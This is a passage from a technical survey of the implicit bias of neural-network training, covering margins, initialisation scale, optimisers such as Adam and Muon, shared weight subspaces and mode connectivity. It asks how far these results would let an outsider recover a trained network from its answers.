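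θ approaches that direction even more slowly in deep networks, where its length grows only as (log t)^(1/L). When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with a constant step size, the margin kept rising very slowly after the networks had fitted the data. To speed this up, they raised the step size as the loss fell, and the loss dropped below 10^−800, far smaller than ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can represent.

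### Small starting weights

In regression the start keeps its influence, and its scale matters a great deal. Consider one neuron in a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. Under gradient flow on the squared error,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = D\cdot w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = a\,D, \qquad D = \frac1n\sum_{k\ \text{active}} \big(y_k - f(x_k)\big)\,x_k$$

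where the sum runs over the training inputs that activate the neuron. If all the weights start very small, f is close to zero and D is an average of the vectors y_k x_k, whatever the other neurons are doing. The neuron turns towards D (or away from it, if a is negative) at a normal speed, but it needs a long time to grow from almost nothing to a noticeable size. The neurons therefore settle into a few shared directions before the network's output has changed much.

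Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022), followed this process to its end for training inputs that are all perpendicular to one another. Take three inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) with desired outputs 3, 4 and −2. Neurons with positive outgoing weights turn towards (3, 4, 0). They grow first, because their D is longer, and fit the first two examples. Training then slows down near a saddle, a point where the gradient vanishes but the loss is not at a minimum. Eventually the neurons with negative outgoing weights, which have turned towards (0, 0, 1), grow and fit the third example. As the starting scale goes to zero, the trained function approaches

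$$f(x) = \max(0,\,3x_1+4x_2) - \max(0,\,2x_3)$$

This solution also has the smallest weights of any that fit the data. Two separate neurons could fit the first two examples, but they would contribute 7 to ½‖θ‖², compared with 5 for neurons that share the direction (3, 4, 0).

In this example, a hundred-neuron network has 400 weights but ends up computing a function that two neurons could compute. As long as a few neurons start out active on the right examples, the data determine this function but not the weights, because many neurons can point along (3, 4, 0) and how much each contributes depends on the random initialization.

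Requiring perpendicular inputs is a severe restriction, since there can be no more of them than input dimensions. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) allows correlated inputs, but requires that a single ReLU neuron, the teacher, supply the desired outputs and that every training input lie within 45 degrees of the teacher's weight vector. As the starting scale goes to zero, every neuron that remains in the trained network, the student, points in the teacher's direction. The student then computes the teacher's function on all inputs, so gradient flow achieves functional recovery from a finite set of examples.

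Boursier and colleagues conjectured that small starting weights generally lead to the solution with the smallest weights. Chistikov and colleagues disproved this by showing that, on some data sets, a network with neurons in two directions fits the examples with smaller weights than any network with neurons in only one, but training still finds the one-direction network. Whether training finds the smallest weights therefore depends on the data, even within this narrow class of problems.

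The proof also requires extremely small starting weights. For 100 neurons and 10 examples, the scale that Chistikov and colleagues require is below 10^−150 even in the most favourable case. They saw similar behaviour in experiments with ordinary gradient descent and much larger starting weights, so the bound probably comes more from the method of proof than from how training works.

In networks with several layers, the matching effect is a bias towards low-rank weight matrices, which use few independent directions. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each direction, and when the starting weights are small, larger singular values grow faster. In a two-layer linear network, the singular value for each direction at first grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to that direction's strength in the data. If one direction is three times as strong as another, its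 singular value grows a thousandfold while the other's grows tenfold. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) describes this "rich-get-richer" effect in a simplified deep model, where many of the singular values end near zero.

For deep ReLU networks, the proofs cover only the beginning of training. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) analysed the fastest way for small weights to leave the origin, which is a saddle. Along this route, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which guarantees a factor of only 2 in the sixteenth layer. They suggest, but don't prove, that training then passes a series of saddles of increasing rank. According to *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025), rigorous proofs of the whole sequence exist for some simple linear networks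 and for two-layer networks under assumptions about the data. However, Chistikov and colleagues cite a proof by Timor, Vardi and Shamir that gradient flow has no low-rank bias on some small data sets when a ReLU network has several outputs.

### Large starting weights and wide networks

Large starting weights barely need to move. Suppose the output is the product ab of two weights and training must raise it by 1. From a = b = 10, both weights grow to about 10.05, a change of half a percent. From a = b = 0.1 they grow to about 1.005, ten times their original size. In the first case the gradient is almost the same at the end as at the beginning, so a linear approximation describes training well:

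$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Very wide networks behave this way when suitably initialised, because each neuron needs to contribute only a tiny part of the change. Researchers call this the lazy regime, and they call the approximation the linearised network.

The least-squares solution now applies again, with the gradients ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) in place of the inputs. With squared error, training ends at the nearest solution to θ₀ in the linearised network, so the start and the data together fix both the weights and the function. The change in the function has the form

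$$f(x;\theta_\infty) - f(x;\theta_0) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

Someone who knew the starting weights and the training inputs could compute everything on the right-hand side except the n coefficients aᵢ. Each query would then give one linear equation in these coefficients, and n well-chosen queries would be enough to solve for them. Recovery would be as easy as for the linear family of secret strings, up to the accuracy of the approximation.

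An outsider normally knows neither. In the limit of infinite width, the inner products of gradients no longer depend on the random draw, but the starting function f(x; θ₀) still does, and part of it remains in the trained network. Chistikov and colleagues note that the lazy regime also lacks the bias towards few effective neurons and tends to generalise less well. Recovery in the large-scale setting is therefore mathematically simple for someone with the training record, but small starting weights remove more of the randomness that an outsider can't know.

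### Surfaces that trajectories cannot leave

The results so far depend on the data or the starting scale. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, looked for constraints that come from the architecture alone. A structural invariant manifold is a smooth surface in weight space, of any dimension, with the property that gradient flow starting on it stays on it for every data set and loss function. Their first example has two neurons with an exponential activation:

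$$F(x) = a_1 e^{w_1 x} + a_2 e^{w_2 x}$$

If a₁ = a₂ and w₁ = w₂ at the start, the neurons stay identical throughout training. The network then has four weights but can only compute functions of the form 2a e^(wx), as one neuron would. Neurons that start out different never become exactly equal in finite time. Apart from the whole weight space, the set where the neurons are equal and the set where they differ are the only structural invariant manifolds of this network.

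Zhao and colleagues find such surfaces in general by using the fact that the gradient of any loss is a combination of gradients of the network's output at the training inputs. From a given start, they collect all the points reachable by following output gradients, forwards or backwards, for every possible input. These sets divide up the weight space, and no training trajectory can cross from one to another. A linear model with independent features has only one such set, the whole space. For typical two-layer networks with smooth activations, all the invariant surfaces come from symmetries such as reordering the neurons.

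A random start almost never lies exactly on one of these lower-dimensional manifolds, so they don't rule out any function that ordinary training might reach. They matter because a trajectory that starts close to a manifold can stay near it for a long time, during which the network behaves almost like a smaller network. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could explain how a large network learns a simple target from fewer examples than it has weights, but they haven't proved it.

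Their analysis requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Boursier and colleagues use a different constraint in their proof. Under gradient flow, a² − ‖w‖² stays constant for each neuron, where a is the outgoing weight and w contains the incoming weights, including the bias. For example, if a neuron computes 3 max(0, 2x − 2) at some point in training, the difference is 3² − (2² + 2²) = 1 and remains 1 as the weights change. This constraint fixes each neuron's scale, which Deng and colleagues removed from their count of possible networks. It narrows down the weights but excludes no function, since rescaling a neuron can give a² − ‖w‖² any value without changing the function. With small starting weights, all these differences are close to zero, so an outsider who has recovered a neuron's function could also work out its scale.

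### Changing the optimiser

These results concern plain gradient descent or gradient flow. Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. In the least-squares example, the weights then travel from (0, 0) along (1, 1) and end at (5/3, 5/3) instead of (1, 2). This is the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible.

The same difference appears in classification. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves that a broad family of methods, each defined by a way of measuring the size of the weights, leads to KKT points of the margin problem for that measure. Gradient descent uses the ordinary length, and sign descent uses the largest absolute weight, or max norm. If the only training example is (1, 2) with the label +1, the weights approach the direction (1, 2) under gradient descent and (1, 1) under sign descent, so the two methods give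 the input (3, −2) opposite labels.

Adam's bias is harder to characterise. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam resembles sign descent. In their first 2026 paper, Gronich and Vardi proved that Adam reaches a KKT point for the max norm in smooth homogeneous networks if the direction of the weights converges and the step size shrinks fast enough (faster than 1/√t for a two-layer network). In their experiments on 2,048 handwritten digits, each optimiser they compared achieved its largest relative margin in roughly the norm the theory predicts, and ReLU networks behaved similarly.

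Adam behaves differently when the step size is constant or shrinks slowly, as it often does in training runs. Gronich and Vardi (2026) showed in *Watch Your Step* that the loss then falls so quickly that the large gradients from early training continue to dominate Adam's average of squared gradients. The relative sizes of the divisors stop changing, and Adam becomes gradient descent with a separate fixed scaling for each weight, set by what happened early in the run. With Adam's common setting of 0.999 for this average, the theory implies that the loss eventually halves about every 1,400 steps, largely regardless of the step-size schedule.

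When Adam trains a network with more than two layers at a constant step size, no single measure of size describes where it ends up. The proof uses two training examples and a deep linear network with one neuron per layer, which can only compute a linear function of its input. Changing only the starting weights can steer the final direction to any point in a whole region. Gradient descent on a deep linear network would approach the same largest-margin classifier from any starting weights that fit the data. Adam can therefore preserve information about the starting weights that gradient descent would gradually lose, so an outsider trying to recover the network has to allow for more possible functions.

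Smaller implementation details also affect which solution Adam reaches. Adam adds a small stability constant to its divisor, and *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) finds that once the gradients become small enough, this constant pulls linear classifiers away from the max-norm solution and towards that of gradient descent. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam reaches gradient descent's solution when it uses one example per step, and the max-norm solution when it uses all of them.

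Muon, a newer optimiser for large language models, treats the gradient of each layer as a matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. If the only training example is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, gradient descent learns weights in the ratio 2 to 1 and idealised Muon learns equal weights. Practical versions set the singular values only approximately, using five steps of a polynomial formula and a stabilising constant of 10^−7. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that such a version ends at gradient descent's solution in linear classification, because the formula just multiplies the gradient by a fixed number once the gradient is much smaller than the constant. For logistic loss, their proof requires a step size below one billionth with the usual constants and inputs of length 1, so the theorem may not describe real runs.

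Muon also changes the order in which a network learns. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that a simplified version of Muon trains deep linear networks faster because it avoids saddles. But it loses the gradual progression from simple to complex functions, because all the singular directions grow together. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that the noise from small batches restores this progression. Whether an intermediate network has low rank can therefore depend on the batch size as well as the optimiser.

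The choice of optimiser can change the shape of the function as well as its margin. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate one cluster of points from two others. The best boundary between the classes has a bend in it. Gradient descent turned all the neurons towards plus or minus the first coordinate and learned a straight boundary, while Adam also used the second coordinate and learned a bent one. Vasudeva and colleagues proved the difference for gradient flow and sign descent, assuming unlimited data, fixed outgoing weights and a simplified loss. In the limit of infinite width, their two classifiers return the signs of

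$$x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3x_1 + |x_2|$$

On the input (−0.1, 1), the first outputs −1 and the second outputs +1. In this setting, the optimiser and the data determine the function, and the random initialisation affects only which of a few directions each neuron points in.

### Where the proofs stop

No one has yet proved which function a deep network reaches when it is trained with finite steps on real data. Lyu and Li proved their finite-step results only for smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. Gronich and Vardi's results for Adam and Muon extend to ReLU networks if the directions of the gradients of the network's outputs converge, but this condition appeared to fail in their experiments on digits. The homogeneity assumption excludes most networks with biases in their deeper layers. It also excludes networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and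 are standard in language models. The margin theorems also assume that the network classifies every training example correctly, which a language model can't do on ordinary text because the same words often have several possible continuations.

Even for small networks, there may be no simple rule for which solution gradient descent selects. Chistikov and colleagues cite a proof by Vardi and Shamir that, for a single ReLU neuron trained with squared error, no non-trivial measure of the weights describes which solution gradient flow selects. The selection may still be predictable, but only by following the whole training trajectory.

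Most of these theorems are hard to apply in practice because they describe the limit of training forever. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi tested their predictions about Adam by training three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 digits until the loss reached 10^−20. The results matched the theory well, with the fastest-shrinking step size giving the largest max-norm margins. They then used a standard starting scale and Adam's usual stability constant. The constant made little difference for most of the run, and the ordering of the margins persisted even after it began to matter. When training stops much earlier, the best way to estimate the training prior is still to train many copies from different starting weights and compare the trained networks.

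## Do separately trained networks share a region of weight space?

If training concentrates networks in a small part of weight space, separately trained networks should end up close together. But reordering a network's neurons also moves it to a different point in weight space, without changing its function. Take the two-neuron network from earlier:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\,2x-2) \;-\; 4\max(0,\,x-3)$$

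Averaging the parameters of the network's two orderings gives both neurons incoming weight 1.5, bias −2.5 and outgoing weight −0.5, so the averaged network computes −max(0, 1.5x − 2.5). At x = 5 it outputs −5, whereas f outputs 16.

Some pairs of networks give the same label to nearly every test image, although no known reordering of their neurons aligns their weights. If two networks had similar raw weights, that would directly narrow an outsider's search. If their weights were similar only after reordering, the search would narrow once the outsider had chosen an order for the neurons. Similar function might be enough for approximate recovery, but it barely constrains the weights.

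### Looking for a common subspace

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) propose that the raw weights of networks with the same architecture end up in nearly the same low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of data, task or initialisation. They examined more than 1,100 models, including about 500 vision transformers (image classifiers), 50 versions of the language model LLaMA-3-8B and 500 adapters for another language model, Mistral-7B. An adapter, or LoRA, adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. Training changes only B and A and leaves W fixed.

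Their method works on one layer at a time. They stack the layer's weights from all the models, subtract the mean and apply a singular value decomposition. This finds the direction in which the models vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. They keep either a fixed number of leading directions, such as 16, or enough to reach a chosen share of the total variance. Each model's weights are then approximately

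$$\theta \approx \mu + z_1u_1 + z_2u_2 + \dots + z_ku_k$$

where μ is the mean, the u's are the directions that all the models share, and the z's are the coordinates of one particular model.

For example, suppose four networks have the weights (11, 4, 7), (9, 4, 7), (10, 4.1, 7) and (10, 3.9, 7). Their mean is (10, 4, 7), and the first weight accounts for 99% of the variance around it. Keeping only the variation in that weight reproduces the first two networks exactly but replaces the other two with the mean.

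Among the adapters and vision transformers, most of the variance in each layer fell in 16 or fewer directions. Kaushik and colleagues then tested the models after projecting them onto the subspace spanned by these directions. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 94.1% for vision transformers that had helped define the subspace. It fell from 91.3% to 87.8%, or about 40% more errors, for a handful that had not. For adapters on nine held-out tasks, the overlap between the models' answers and the reference answers fell from 73.7 to 72.3 when the subspace came from 450 other adapters, and to 55.8 when it came from only 50.

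### A common ancestor

These results look less surprising given where the models came from:

| Collection | Models | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | one pretrained model |
| Vision transformers | about 500 | one pretrained model |
| LLaMA-3-8B | about 50 | pretrained weights |
| GPT-2, a language model | 177 | mostly pretrained weights |
| Flan-T5, a language model | 8 | one pretrained model |
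| StyleGAN2, an image generator | 20 | random weights, with a few exceptions |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 9 | random weights |
| Generators of 3D shapes | 20 | random weights |

One caption in the paper describes the vision transformers as randomly initialised, but the appendix lists them as fine-tuned versions of a single public model, meaning that each was made by training that model further on new data. The fine-tuned collections are also less varied than their size suggests, because roughly two thirds of the GPT-2 models belong to one series of models named after software projects.

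Subtracting the mean from such a collection removes the common ancestor. If fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights W₀ by Δᵢ in model i, then

$$W_i - \overline{W} = (W_0 + \Delta_i) - (W_0 + \overline{\Delta}) = \Delta_i - \overline{\Delta}$$

The decomposition therefore describes how fine-tuning moved one network, and adding the mean back restores the pretrained weights in every reconstruction. If the mean were not subtracted, the overlap would look even greater. In the four-network example, a single direction close to (10, 4, 7) would account for more than 99.8% of the total squared length, because all four networks started from nearly the same place.

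Kaushik and colleagues compare their variance curves with a baseline in which the models learn independent directions, but nobody would expect copies of one network to do that. They also tried projecting adapters onto the leftover directions, and the much worse results confirm that the leading directions matter for adapters. A stricter control would use the mean alone, with each classifier's own last layer attached, to measure how much the 16 directions add to the pretrained network. When each model is treated as one long vector, 50 models span at most 49 directions around their mean, however many weights they have, so only tests on held-out models can show that a subspace also fits models outside the collection that produced it.

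The adapter results have a further weakness, which the paper acknowledges. Replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged for any invertible matrix R, so the analysis depends on which matrices people stored, not only on the correction they produce. Findings about adapters also may not apply to full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different singular value structure.

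A subspace shared by fine-tuned versions of one model could still be useful to an outsider. Many models in use are fine-tuned from public ones, and anyone can download a few hundred versions of the same model and compute the leading directions. But this only shows what fine-tuning does to a known starting point. Testing the stronger claim, that separately trained networks share a region of weight space, requires networks trained from different random initializations.

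### Networks trained from scratch

The nine ResNet-50 models are the clearest test of that claim, because each began from its own random weights and most of their datasets have little in common. They include everyday objects, faces, medical scans and house numbers. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of the networks, with a mean original accuracy of 81.00%, while keeping different shares of the variance:

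| Variance kept | Accuracy, target used to find the directions | Accuracy, target left out |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.71% | 56.69% |
| 70% | 71.56% | 69.97% |
| 80% | 78.26% | 77.91% |
| 90% | 80.45% | 80.41% |
| 95% | 80.85% | 80.85% |

Leaving out the target makes almost no difference from 80% upwards, so the networks do have something in common. But the shared subspace is much smaller than a subspace of a whole layer's weights. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. The method splits each layer into its kernels and looks for directions that all the kernels share. For a 3×3 kernel, the shared subspace lies in a nine-dimensional space.

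A standard ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3×3 kernels. When Kaushik and colleagues later retrained only the coordinates, they used 1.28 million coordinates to capture 60% of the variance and 2.10 million to capture 80%, or between one and two per kernel. If the nine entries of a kernel were independent and equally variable, one direction would capture only 11% of the variance. Separately trained networks therefore do share a pattern in how neighbouring weights vary together. But an outsider who knew this pattern would still have to find more than a million coordinates, as well as the roughly 12 million weights in 1×1 kernels, which this method can't compress because each kernel is a single number.

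The reordering symmetry makes it hard to do better with whole layers. Random initialisation, gradient descent and Adam all treat the neurons in a hidden layer alike, so every ordering of a trained network's neurons is equally likely. Over many independent runs, all the neurons in a layer must therefore have the same average weights and the same variation around that average. In a layer of d neurons, apart from shifts that all the neurons share, the directions of variation come in groups of at least d − 1 with equal variance. With 512 neurons, 16 directions could therefore capture at most 16/511, or about 3%, of the variation that isn't a shared shift. A small subspace for whole layers is possible only if someone first puts the neurons of different networks in a matching order, or if the networks inherited their order from a common ancestor.

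The results for the two other collections are inconclusive. For the StyleGAN2 generators, Kaushik and colleagues again looked for common directions among 3×3 kernels, this time in nine layers and keeping 90% of the variance. The average quality score of the generated pictures hardly changed, but the pictures differed from the originals by about 20 decibels on a standard scale, or a typical pixel error of a tenth of the full brightness range, so the rebuilt generator did not compute the same function as the original. For the generators of 3D shapes, the subspace kept 95% of the variance, and the average distance between the generated and true shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087. The results varied a great deal between shapes, and the paper reports no test in which the target network was left out when the subspace was computed.

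The paper's main theorem doesn't fill the gap either. It imagines a population of tasks, each with an ideal function, and asks how well T trained models reveal the k directions in which these functions vary most. If P is the projection onto the true directions and P̃ the projection onto the estimated ones, then with high probability

$$\|\tilde P - P\| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\gamma}\left(c_1B^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(c_2/\delta)}{T}} + 2B\,\bar\eta + \overline{\eta^2}\right)$$

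Here γ is the gap in variance between the last direction kept and the next one, B limits the size of the functions, η is the error in each trained model, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Using four times as many models halves the first term. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that this result is about estimating a shared subspace and doesn't prove that trained networks have a small one.

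The theorem is also about functions, whereas the hypothesis is about weights. The paper connects the two only for linearised networks that all start from the same weights and train without weight decay, a common addition to training that keeps shrinking the weights. Another theorem in the paper covers separately trained networks, but it assumes that each layer's weights come to align with the main directions of that layer's inputs. According to the paper, proving this assumption for nonlinear networks in general is an open problem.

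### Changing one weight at the start

Even sharing a starting point doesn't guarantee that networks stay together. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, altered one very slightly, and trained both with the same data in the same order. They removed every other source of randomness, so any difference at the end came from the alteration. To compare the trained networks θ and θ′, they measured the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along the straight line between them:

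$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')\Big]$$

A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. The two orderings of f have a large barrier between them, because the network halfway along the line outputs −5 where it should output 16.

The main experiments trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At the start of training, changing a single weight, or altering the weights by 0.01% of their initial size, reliably led to a large barrier. The same alterations had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and halfway through training only alterations 10% as large as the initial weights still produced a barrier. This early sensitivity helps explain how small irregularities in graphics processors could have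 kept Jagielski and colleagues from reproducing their networks exactly. An outsider who knows the starting weights to four decimal places may still not know which basin the network reached, but a saved copy from halfway through training would identify the basin fairly well.

Longer warm-up (a gradual increase in step size at the start), larger batches and a wider, shallower architecture made training more stable. Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Combining the wider, shallower architecture with longer warm-up helped more than either change alone, but it didn't eliminate the barriers caused by alterations at the start of training.

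Kwok and colleagues also tested whether the copies differed only in the order of their neurons. They reordered one copy's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, but the barriers didn't shrink. The search is approximate, so a better reordering might exist, but the same method does lower barriers between networks that start from different random weights. Copies with larger barriers between them also differed more in their internal responses to pictures. So the alteration probably changed the function the network learned, not just the order of its neurons.

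The distance between the two copies' weights grew during training, but not exponentially, as it does in simple chaotic systems. In the image experiments, copies that ended further apart also had higher barriers between them. Fine-tuned language models showed little or no such relationship, so weight distance alone is a poor guide to how differently two networks behave.

Fine-tuned networks were generally far more stable than randomly initialised ones, which fits the clustering that Kaushik and colleagues found among models with a common ancestor. But longer pretraining didn't always make them more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, the version pretrained longest had the largest barriers on two language tasks.

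Even so, separately trained networks could share a subspace, since two distant basins can lie in the same plane. But knowing the subspace wouldn't be enough to predict a network's coordinates within it, because they would still depend on tiny details of how training starts.

### Paths between solutions

Separately trained networks can be connected by curved paths along which the loss stays low, even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found such paths in 2018, and Kwok and colleagues cite work suggesting that they connect most or even all solutions. This property is called mode connectivity. The connected set could still be enormous and extend across much of weight space.

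Reordering one network's neurons can sometimes keep the loss low along the straight line between two networks. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most barriers between separately trained networks would disappear under the right reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues developed practical methods for finding such reorderings and brought the barrier close to zero for some sufficiently wide image classifiers. This is better evidence of concentration than mode connectivity is, because it suggests that many apparently separate solutions are rearrangements of points in a single basin. Narrower networks often keep a barrier, although the search may have missed the best reordering.

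The methods need the weights or internal activity of both networks, so they can't help someone who sees only the target's answers. Kwok and colleagues note that even networks that share a basin, with no barrier between them, can perform differently on individual examples.

### Training in a random slice

An older line of research seems at first to support concentration. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), Li and colleagues drew random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with d columns, and trained only the d numbers z in

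$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

A network with 199,210 weights reached 90% of its usual performance on handwritten digits when training adjusted only d = 750 numbers, which together determined all the weights. The smallest d that reaches this level is called the intrinsic dimension. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues reported that adjusting 200 such numbers could fine-tune the language model RoBERTa to 90% of its full performance at recognising paraphrases.

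Li and colleagues drew the slice at random, and a different slice would have worked as well, so their result doesn't mean that solutions lie in one small subspace. In three dimensions, a random plane will usually cut a long curve. A random line will miss the curve but has a good chance of cutting a large surface. In p dimensions, a random d-dimensional slice typically meets a set of solutions only if the set has at least p − d dimensions. An intrinsic dimension of 750 therefore suggests a solution set with about 198,460 dimensions. Good solutions are so plentiful that almost any 750-dimensional slice contains some.

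Larsen and colleagues showed in 2021 that the required dimension depends on the starting point and on how low the loss has to go, as well as on the task. Training normally for a short time before choosing the slice reduces the required dimension.

Gur-Ari and colleagues reported in 2018 that, soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly in the subspace of directions in which the loss curves most steeply, which has about as many dimensions as there are classes. But when Song and colleagues restricted the steps to this subspace in 2024, the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the part of each step that lay in the subspace, training worked about as well as before. Most of the gradient was moving the weights back and forth across a steep valley in the loss, while the small remainder brought it down.

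### What a known subspace would buy

Suppose an outsider does know a mean μ and k directions u, and the target lies in the subspace they define. In a linearised network,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\mu) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} z_j\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\mu)\cdot u_j$$

Only the k coordinates are unknown, so k independent answers determine the network, just as n answers would for someone with the starting weights and the n training inputs. Someone who didn't know the subspace would need p independent answers to find all p weights. For a network with a million weights and 16 coordinates, knowing the subspace reduces the number of answers needed from a million to 16, and the equations are easy to solve.

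A linear model with three weights shows the calculation. Let μ = (1, 2, 0) and let the weights vary only along u = (1, 0, 1), so they are (1 + z, 2, z). The input (1, 1, 1) gives the output 3 + 2z. If the target answers 7, then z = 2 and its weights are (3, 2, 2). One query recovers all three weights, which would otherwise take three queries. The query's output must depend on z, so the input (1, 0, −1) would not work, because it gives the output 1 whatever z is.

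Real subspaces need more coordinates than this, because each layer has its own set. Kaushik and colleagues fitted vision transformers to new datasets by training about 10,000 coordinates instead of 86 million weights. This reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 90.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and from 98.8% to 90.1% on pictures of flowers. They trained on correct labels rather than a target's answers, but the experiment suggests that searching over coordinates can be practical for descendants of a known model.

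For networks trained from scratch, even the linear approximation lacks a good starting point. Averaging many independently trained networks produces hidden layers whose neurons are nearly identical, and the target network is usually too far from this average for gradients computed there to be useful.

Weights outside the subspace cause errors too. If the true weights in the small example were (3, 2.5, 2), the target would output 7.5. The outsider would conclude that z = 2.25 and report (3.25, 2, 2.25). The error in the second weight, which the subspace doesn't account for, would make the other two wrong as well.

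A subspace that captures nearly all the variance may still miss what determines the function, because variance measures how much weights differ, not how much those differences affect the output. For example, the last two of the four networks from earlier output 41 and 39 on the input (0, 10, 0), but both output 40 after projection onto the direction with 99% of the variance. The ResNet-50 results show the same effect in real networks, since keeping 60% of the variance lowered accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

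Training from different random starts can make this worse. Gradient descent leaves most of the random starting spread in flat directions, so the directions that vary most between networks may be those that affect the loss least. An outsider who wants a subspace for recovery would do better to rank directions by how much they change the outputs, but that ranking depends on which inputs matter, and the outsider would need a set of comparable networks to measure it.

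## When is learning a network from its answers provably easy or hard?

Learning theorists try to prove that a method for recovering a network will work or that none exists. Comparisons of trained networks can't prove either, though they can make recovery look plausible. Theorists start with assumptions about the target network's weights, the source of the inputs and what the learner may see or choose. Then they ask whether any efficient algorithm succeeds, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

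A learner given random examples receives pairs (x, f(x)), with each x drawn from some distribution, and must output a predictor that does well on new inputs from the same distribution. The predictor can take any form, so this is approximate recovery. A learner with queries picks each x itself. A statistical-query algorithm specifies a function of the input and the label and receives its average over the distribution, to within a tolerance τ, without seeing individual examples. Gradient descent with large batches comes close to this, because a gradient is an average over examples.

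### Parity

These kinds of access differ clearly for the linear family from earlier, whose members return the parity of a hidden subset of n input bits. With correct labels, Gaussian elimination finds the subset from a few more than n random examples.

Now suppose that each label is wrong with probability 1/4. Gaussian elimination combines equations, so a single wrong label can spoil the solution. A batch of 128 examples has no wrong labels with probability 0.75^128, or about one in 10^16. With 1,000 bits, and so 1,000 examples, the chance is about one in 10^125. No known method runs in polynomial time, though some are better than waiting for a clean batch. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) gives one form of the usual assumption, that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability once the number of bits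 is large enough.

Queries make the noisy problem easy. To test whether bit i belongs to the subset, the learner can query a random input, flip bit i and query again. Without noise, the two answers differ exactly when the bit belongs. With noise, the comparison is wrong with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, which is less than half, so a majority vote over many random inputs is correct with high probability. With 300 pairs for each of 128 bits, or 76,800 queries, the chance of getting any bit wrong is below one in a thousand.

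Statistical-query algorithms struggle even when every label is correct. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their labels are uncorrelated. Consider a query whose values lie between −1 and 1, and let c_s be the amount by which its average changes when the labels come from parity s instead of coin flips. Because the parities are uncorrelated,

$$\sum_s c_s^2 \le 1$$

and at most 1/τ² of the 2^n parities can change the average by more than τ. For all the others, the learner may receive the same answer that coin flips would give. With 128 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million secrets, so finding the right one takes about 3 × 10^32 queries. This bound rests on no unproven assumption, but it applies only to algorithms that work with averages. Gaussian elimination escapes it by using individual examples.

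### Random weights, with inputs chosen afterwards

Learning networks with arbitrary weights from examples is hard under several assumptions. In 2006, for example, Klivans and Sherstov proved a result implying that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn if it is hard to find the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. But such proofs use weights chosen to make learning hard, so networks with more typical weights may be easier to learn.

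Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, tested this hope on a very small architecture. Their networks have n inputs and one hidden layer of about log² n ReLU neurons, which is about a hundred for n = 1,000 with logarithms to base 2. The output is the sum of the neurons' values, capped at 1:

$$h_W(x) = \min\Big\{1,\ \sum_i \max(0,\ w_i\cdot x)\Big\}$$

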